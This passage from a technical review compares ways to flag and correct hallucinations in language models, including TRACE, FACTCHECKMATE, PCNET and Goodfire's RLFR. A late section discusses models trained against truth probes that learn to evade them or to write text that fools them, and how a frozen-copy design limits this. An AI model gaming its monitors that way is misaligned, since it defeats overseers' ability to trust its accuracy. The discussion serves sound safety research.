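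2. **One direction, in some models: combine two sets of scores.** If b is the final layer's scores and t is a set that blends evidence from several depths, the new scores are (1 − λ)b + λt. TRACE changes the scores only if t separates the top two candidates more widely than b does. In that case, λ is 1 if t raises the score of the final layer's favorite and −1 if it doesn't.
3. **One direction, in the remaining models: go back to the start.** If the final layer gives even its favorite a low score, TRACE uses the scores from depth 0, before any layer has run. Otherwise it keeps the final answer.

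An index calculated from the model's weights decides between the last two rules, so that choice is the same for every question.

Ranade tested TRACE on 15 models with TruthfulQA and two sets from HaluEval, one of questions and one of summaries. The main measure, MC1, is the share of items for which the true candidate gets the highest score. TRACE raised MC1 in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.26 percentage points. The average gain was about 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on the HaluEval questions and 17.0 on the summaries.

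The larger gains on HaluEval may have little to do with recovering the truth. Each item has two candidates, so guessing would score 50%, but the unaltered models scored below that in 17 of the 30 combinations. Gemma-3-1B chose the true summary 30.2% of the time. Always choosing its less preferred summary would have scored 69.8%, and TRACE scored 77.4%. Models may be favoring a certain length or style, so a method could gain a lot by reversing their choices.

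Under Rule 2, TRACE sometimes selects a candidate that both sets of scores, b and t, rank below the final layer's choice. When λ is −1, the new scores are 2b − t. With two candidates, this changes the answer only if t favors the final layer's choice more than twice as strongly as b does.

The third rule is no more convincing as a way of recovering knowledge. At depth 0, attention hasn't yet moved information between tokens, so the scores can't depend on the question. If they improve accuracy, it is probably because they favor some general feature of the true candidates' wording.

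The evidence for choosing a layer separately for each input comes from rule 1. Removing it lowered the average gain from 12.26 to 10.15 points. The entire loss was on TruthfulQA, because the rule never applies to items with two candidates. The rule accounts for about 6.3 of the 6.7 points gained on that benchmark. On one question about the Chinese zodiac, all 15 models preferred a false answer at the final layer. TRACE corrected 12 of them, choosing layers that ranged from 3 to 31. However, Ranade didn't compare this rule with the best single layer for each model, so the benefit of choosing a layer for each input is unknown.

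TRACE ranks answers supplied to it, so its results don't show that it can correct free text. Someone who asks when the Tay Bridge fell doesn't normally provide a list of years. A system could have the model propose some, but Gekhman and colleagues found that even 1,000 samples often didn't include the right answer. Better ranking may not make the model generate the right answer more often, either. In Simhi and colleagues' open-book test, Llama-2 with constant steering of the residual stream ranked the right answer above its remembered one 81% of the time but generated the right answer only 0.5% of the time.

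### When finding the source helps

Locating the source of an error seems to matter most when the steering vector is derived from that same location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this with the attention heads that inference-time intervention (ITI) selects for truthfulness. With ITI's simple vectors, steering the selected heads gave very different results from steering random ones. But with vectors optimized to make the model prefer truthful answers, steering 16 random heads often worked as well as steering the selected heads, which nearly matched retraining the whole model.

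*IDEEA* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. Many heads contain almost no information about truthfulness, so the difference between their average activations on true and false answers is mostly noise. Adding that noise harms the model without making it more truthful. An optimized vector avoids this problem because training can find a useful change even at a head that originally had no role in the behavior.

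Localization can also help when the alternative is a poor default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers to edit in Gemma 3. On a fine-grained test of whether edits generalized, layers found by tracing scored 75.0 and the last three layers scored 70.9. On a similar test of whether edits left other knowledge unchanged, the traced layers scored 17.4 and the last three scored 19.8. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3 on the first test and 19.7 on the second. The last three layers are a weak comparison, though, because the last layer was the one place where ROME clearly failed in GPT-J.

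A stronger reason to look for an error's source is that it can show which kind of intervention to use. The right intervention depends on whether the model failed to retrieve the fact, selected the wrong one or suppressed a refusal. An engineer who knows which of these happened doesn't have to intervene at the layer where the error began.

Intervening at the layer where an error arises might also do less damage. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning did less damage in some tests, but they didn't compare layers.

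### A fair comparison of layers

A researcher could largely answer this question by testing interventions at other layers under the same conditions as at the layer where the error arises. The researcher would take questions that a model answers wrongly in one wording and correctly in another, then patch activations from the correct run into the failing one to identify a source layer for each error. The researcher would repeat this with several wordings and separately analyze errors whose source layer kept changing.

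The experiment would then test the same kind of intervention on each error at four layers: the error's own source, the source of a different error, the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions, and a random layer. The intervention can't be the patch used to identify the source, because that patch already contains the right answer and defines which layer counts as the source. One round could use a simple steering vector and another could use an optimized edit, since location seems to matter more for simple vectors.

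A fair comparison of the four layers would need the same training examples, number of adjustable parameters and search over strengths for each. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the effective layers vary greatly between concepts, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) offers a practical search procedure that scans every layer at two strengths, then tries nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one, using a separate set of validation examples.

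The researcher would score freely written answers and compare the layers at strengths that break the same share of previously right answers. Detecting an increase in repairs from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 errors per layer if each layer had its own set, and probably fewer if every error went through all four conditions. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.)

If the specific layer where an error arises matters, intervening there should work better than intervening at the layer where a different error arises. If only the typical depth matters, both layers should work equally well, and better than a random layer. If the layer where the error arises is a better site only for simple vectors, its advantage should disappear when the researcher optimizes the edit.

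## What flagging and correcting cost, and methods that combine them

Unlike flagging, correction can make a true statement false, whichever layer an engineer chooses. Each approach also leaves some errors in place, takes time and requires a certain kind of access to the model.

| What the system does | Errors that remain | Cost to true statements | Delay | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags doubtful claims | All, some with a warning | Readers may recheck or distrust them | Very little with a probe, several times the computation with repeated sampling | Activations for a probe, text for sampling |
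| Withholds doubtful claims | Those the detector misses | The reader loses any that it wrongly flags | Same as flagging | Same as flagging |
| Looks up doubtful claims | Those the detector or the search misses | Small if the sources are reliable | A search or a second model for each flag | Text, plus whatever the detector needs |
| Alters every token | Those the method fails to fix | It may corrupt any of them without warning | From almost none (ITI) to about five times as long (DeLTa) | Weights |
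| Corrects only doubtful claims | Those it misses or fails to fix | It may corrupt those it wrongly flags | The detector's time plus the repair's | Usually weights |

Limited access to a model often rules out some of these options. In Huang's comparison of ten methods, those that search for evidence, revise a draft or abstain need only text, while contrastive decoding needs token probabilities or the predictions of intermediate layers. Steering can also require many trials beforehand to find a good layer and strength.

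A system can withhold a doubtful claim without withholding the whole answer. If a document gives the place of an event but not the date, the system can state only the place. Huang describes a method called conformal factuality, which splits a full draft into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that fall below a threshold chosen on labeled examples. The method can guarantee a certain reliability on average if new questions resemble the labeled ones, but it can't guarantee that a particular answer is reliable. A strict threshold may also leave very little text.

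### When replacing flagged claims reduces errors

Suppose a detector raises N flags, a share p of them are right, and the system rewrites every flagged claim. If it fixes a share s of the false claims, it removes N·p·s errors. If it spoils a share d of the true ones, it adds N·(1 − p)·d errors. The total therefore falls only if

p·s > (1 − p)·d.

In the invented example near the start, 20 of 25 flags were right, and the system fixed 8 of those 20 errors but made 2 of the 5 wrongly flagged answers false. The left side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The difference, 0.24, multiplied by 25 flags gives a net reduction of six errors.

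RLFR, a system described below, had a precision p of 0.85 and fixed a share s of 0.22. The left side is then 0.187 and the right side can't exceed 0.15, so replacement reduces errors even if it makes every wrongly flagged claim false. If the precision were instead 0.30, the condition would become d < 0.066/0.70, or about 0.09, so the system would have to leave more than nine in ten of the wrongly flagged claims intact.

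Precision depends on how often the model makes mistakes as well as on the detector. If a share π of all claims are false, and the detector catches a share r of those but wrongly flags a share f of the true ones, then

p = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe caught 72% of false entities and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. At those rates, its precision would be 64% if 20% of the entities were false, but only 27% if 5% were. The same detector and repair method could therefore help a model that makes many errors but harm one that makes few, because most of the entities flagged for repair would already be correct.

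The condition assumes that spoiling a true claim is as bad as leaving a false one alone. If spoiling a true claim is k times as bad, the right side becomes k·(1 − p)·d. With RLFR's figures and d = 1, replacement stops being worthwhile once k exceeds about 1.25.

Errors that the detector misses don't appear in the condition, because the system leaves them unchanged. But they limit the benefit, since a system that catches half of the errors can't directly repair more than half.

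### Correcting only when a detector fires

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, built an early system of this kind, which acts before the model writes anything. A small classifier averages the activations for the question at one layer and predicts whether the answer will be right. If it puts the chance at 30% or less, a second network g adjusts the vector h at the last token of the question:

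h′ = h + g(h).

This adjustment depends on the question, unlike a fixed steering vector. Alnuhait and colleagues trained g to move the model's vector toward the one it has after reading the question with the right answer. The classifier's accuracy was usually above 70% on datasets where guessing would score 50%, and the whole system added about 1.2% to the running time.

Alnuhait and colleagues describe the resulting answers as 34.4% more factual. GPT-4o compared each altered answer with the original, and 34.4% is the average gap between their win rates, not the share of errors the system fixed. They instructed GPT-4o to prefer an answer that showed uncertainty over a wrong one, so some of the wins were abstentions. In one example, the system replaced the wrong actor's name with "(Unknown)".

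They also measured the damage to right answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and medical exam questions. Of 681 flags, 9 were false, and the adjustment made 2 of those 9 answers worse. That gives p = 0.987 and d = 0.22, so fixing 0.3% of the flagged errors would be enough to reduce the total number of errors. But precision was high partly because the model got 1,177 of the 1,362 questions wrong. With the same rates of detection and false alarm, precision would be about 75% for a model that got 20% wrong. The estimate of d is very uncertain because it comes from nine answers.

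Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, instead check for errors at every token. Their detector, PCNET, compresses the final layer's activation vector to 128 numbers, z, and estimates the density C(z), which is high if such vectors are common in true answers. PCNET estimates this density with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products of simple distributions that allows an exact calculation. The risk score is S(z) = −log C(z), so unusual vectors score high. Nielsen and colleagues trained the detector on 250 true and 250 false examples.

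The score determines how strongly the method intervenes:

β = σ(S(z) − τ),

where τ is the threshold that worked best on validation examples. If β is below 0.05, the model writes its usual next token. Otherwise, the method takes the eight most probable tokens, estimates the vector z(c) that would follow each candidate c, and chooses the token with the highest value of

log p(c) − β·S(z(c)).

This favors probable tokens that lead to a state typical of true answers. The low cutoff of 0.05 reduces the chance of missing errors. It corresponds to a score about 2.9 below τ, so the method also intervenes in some states that the detector would classify as true.

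Nielsen and colleagues found that intervening at every token in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters spoiled an average of 53.7% of originally right answers. Using PCNET as a gate protected 79.3% of them. (Their abstract presents 53.7% as a result of the gate, but their results section defines it as the damage without one.) Most of the protection seems to come from the gate and very little from the new way of choosing tokens, since the same gate protected 77–79% of right answers when they combined it with each of five other correction methods, including ITI and DoLa.

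Adding the gate raised the average score on TriviaQA from 49% to 72%. The unaltered models scored 50% because Nielsen and colleagues chose a test set in which half of the answers were wrong. The gate might do much worse on a model that is usually right. It left about 21% of right answers unprotected, and if the intervention made all of those wrong, a model with 90% accuracy would lose 19 right answers in every 100 and could gain at most 10. The gate also fired in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, which is far too often for a system that rarely makes mistakes.

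PCNET's method does not give a model new facts. In a separate test of two of the models on TriviaQA, adding retrieved passages to the prompt gave an average score of 46.5%, compared with 29.0% for PCNET's method. PCNET's method scored higher on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with 57.0% compared with 36.5% for retrieval.

### How RLFR works

The most thorough test of flagging and correction together is RLFR, short for Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the responses that a model generates and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to produce the scores. They developed the method at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and tested it on Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google. It has four stages:

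1. One probe reads Gemma's activations and locates the factual claims in a long answer.
2. Another estimates the risk that each claim is false, and flags the claim if the risk is at least 0.7.
3. A separate prompt shows Gemma the flagged claim. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. During training, two more probes score the response, one for corrections and the other for retractions.

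To train these probes, Prasad and colleagues collected about 77,000 of Gemma's answers to the fact-heavy prompts that Obeso and colleagues had used. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims and checked them with web search. It found 23% unsupported and couldn't determine whether another 12% were supported.

Before training, Gemma was poor at repairing its own errors. Even when told in the prompt that a claim might be false, it maintained 39% of the false claims. Only 15% of its attempted corrections succeeded, and 73% didn't address the actual error. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but it rarely retracted.

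The reward for a response is roughly the probe's estimate of the chance that the response succeeded. Because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and added an adjustable penalty to keep corrections at about 60% of responses. Vague responses receive no reward, and unreadable ones receive a penalty of 0.2.

Early training shows why the penalty was needed. Gemma initially fixed about 4% of the errors that the probes caught. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted half of them but fixed fewer than 3%. Corrections recovered as the penalty took effect, and by step 360, the last, Gemma fixed about 17% of the errors and correctly retracted 36%.

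In use, the full system samples 32 responses for each flagged claim and finds the most common of the three actions. Among the responses that take that action, it selects the one the probe scores highest. It inserts this response after the original claim, which stays in the text, and Gemma continues writing from there. For example, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then added that the correct number was seven.

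The sampling results are also evidence that a model's activations contain information it doesn't express well in words. Before any training, choosing among 256 responses with the probes resolved 34% of the errors caught, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the same responses in writing. Using the probes to select among finished responses avoids the problem of finding a vector that contains the right answer.

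### What RLFR achieved

With the full system running, the trained model still made errors as it wrote. Of every 100 errors, the probes caught about 56 and missed the other 44. Of the 56 caught, Gemma fixed about 12, correctly retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% overall. They divide this into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
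|---|---|
| Training, which made Gemma write fewer errors in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions left in the text, which reduced later errors | 35 |
| Direct repair of flagged claims, minus damage to true ones | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction doesn't depend entirely on training. When the untrained Gemma wrote the corrections, the overall reduction was 31%. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, attributes about 25 percentage points of that reduction to leaving the corrections in the text. An early correction may stop the model from building on a false claim, as the evidence on snowballing suggests, or it may make the model more careful in general. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

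Training barely changed the number of claims Gemma made per answer, which averaged 63.6 before and 63.4 after. With corrections left in the text, the average fell to 59.1, a drop of 7%, while the number of errors before direct repair fell by 45%. Making fewer claims therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. However, the 59.1 seems to include claims inside the corrections, so the rest of the answer may have lost more than 7% of its claims.

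Direct repair works mostly by withdrawing claims. The paper's detailed results imply that retractions added about 11 points and fixes about 7, while damage to true claims subtracted about 5. If only replacing a false statement with a true one counted as success, the net gain would be less than 2 points.

The damage comes from false alarms. The flags had a precision of 0.85, so about one in seven was wrong. The untrained Gemma kept 29–44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but after training, the full system kept none of them. This means d in the inequality was 1, and the fixes alone barely outweighed the damage, at 0.187 to 0.15. The grading counts any change to a true claim as damage without checking the new text, so the real damage may be somewhat lower.

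The reward explains this result, because maintaining a claim always earned no reward and almost any clear attempt to correct or retract it earned some. Prasad and colleagues also trained the reward probes only on responses to false claims, so training never rewarded Gemma for maintaining a true one. Adding true claims to that data and rewarding the model for maintaining them might fix the problem, but the model could then also maintain more false claims.

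A false alarm occasionally ruins a whole answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, Gemma corrected a detail and then wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case. After that, it kept making statements about the case and immediately withdrawing them. Prasad and colleagues found this breakdown in about 3% of answers.

RLFR did little harm to Gemma's other abilities. On nine of ten standard tests, the trained model scored within about one percentage point of the original. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

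Using probes as the reward also saved money. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that having Gemini judge the same responses would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price per search, labeling would have cost roughly $58,000, which makes the saving on a single run closer to sixfold. The labels can be reused, so the saving would grow with each further run on the same model.

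### Training a model to satisfy a probe

A probe measures truth imperfectly, so a model trained to raise the probe's score may learn to exploit its mistakes. The model's activations could change so that the probe no longer detects false statements, or the model could learn to write text that scores well without being true.

Research on other behaviors shows that models can learn to evade detectors used in training, but that this can be avoided. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which training with lie detectors taught models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the setup. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and how strongly training discourages other changes to the model. *Designing Effective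 Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training, and recommends probes that use attention to combine evidence from many tokens.

RLFR's probes also mostly use attention, but its main protection is that the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore can't raise the reward unless they also change the text it generates.

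Prasad and colleagues' results suggest that this worked. The share of errors fixed or retracted was almost the same whether they ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations or on the frozen copy's. The detection probes caught 62% of errors before training and 61% after it, so training didn't make errors noticeably harder to detect. Under grading by Gemini, which played no direct part in the reward, the share of caught errors that Gemma fixed or retracted rose from 17% to 52%.

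Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behavior was far easier than changing its representations. The experiment can't fully support that comparison, because the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model, which removed most of the incentive to change the representations. Testing the comparison would require a second training run in which the probes read the trained model's own activations.

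The frozen copy doesn't prevent the model from writing text that misleads the probes. One failed correction shown in the paper scored 0.785, and further training could make such responses more common. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead to evasion. Gemini's grades are an imperfect check because Gemini also produced the labels used to train the probes. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of bad correction, the probes will reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues manually checked more than 500 examples, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

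Human fact-checkers who hadn't helped label the training data would provide stronger evidence. They could grade responses from several stages of training, and researchers could compare their grades with the probes' scores. If the scores kept rising while the human grades leveled off, the model would be learning to raise its scores without becoming more accurate.

### Choosing a method for a particular use

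The right method depends on how much an error would cost. Suppose a claim has a risk q of being false, a true claim is worth v to the reader, and a false one does harm e. Showing the claim is worth (1 − q)v − qe on average, so withholding it is better when

q > v / (v + e).

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the system should withhold claims that are more than 50% likely to be false. If the harm is 19 times the good, the threshold is 5%. A reader who can check a claim should do so if the expected harm from an error, qe, outweighs the effort of checking. Both rules require risk scores that match the real frequency of errors, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee.

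Flagging suits experts who review the text anyway, since a false alarm takes them only a few minutes to check. An automatic correction that replaces a real citation with a false one could do much more harm, because the false citation would look like the ones around it. A system that makes corrections in this setting should keep the original visible, as RLFR does.

For members of the public, and for software that can't act on a warning, a flag should trigger a search or a call to a stronger model, and the system should abstain only as a last resort. Abstaining whenever a detector fires can withhold many correct answers. More than half of the answers that Liu's filter withheld were right. This policy probably helps a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly, more than it helps a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which guesses on 4%.

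Search is also the best choice for recent events and obscure facts, whoever the reader is, because the model may never have learned them.

The case for correcting during generation is strongest in long answers, where fixing an early error can prevent later ones. Users of a closed model can't do this, but they can search for evidence or use an open-weight model to flag doubtful claims.

Before correcting claims automatically, developers should measure p, s and d on ordinary questions, with the same share of errors as in real use. If few flags are right, the system can search for outside evidence before replacing a claim. If few repairs succeed, retracting the claim is usually safer than guessing at a new one.
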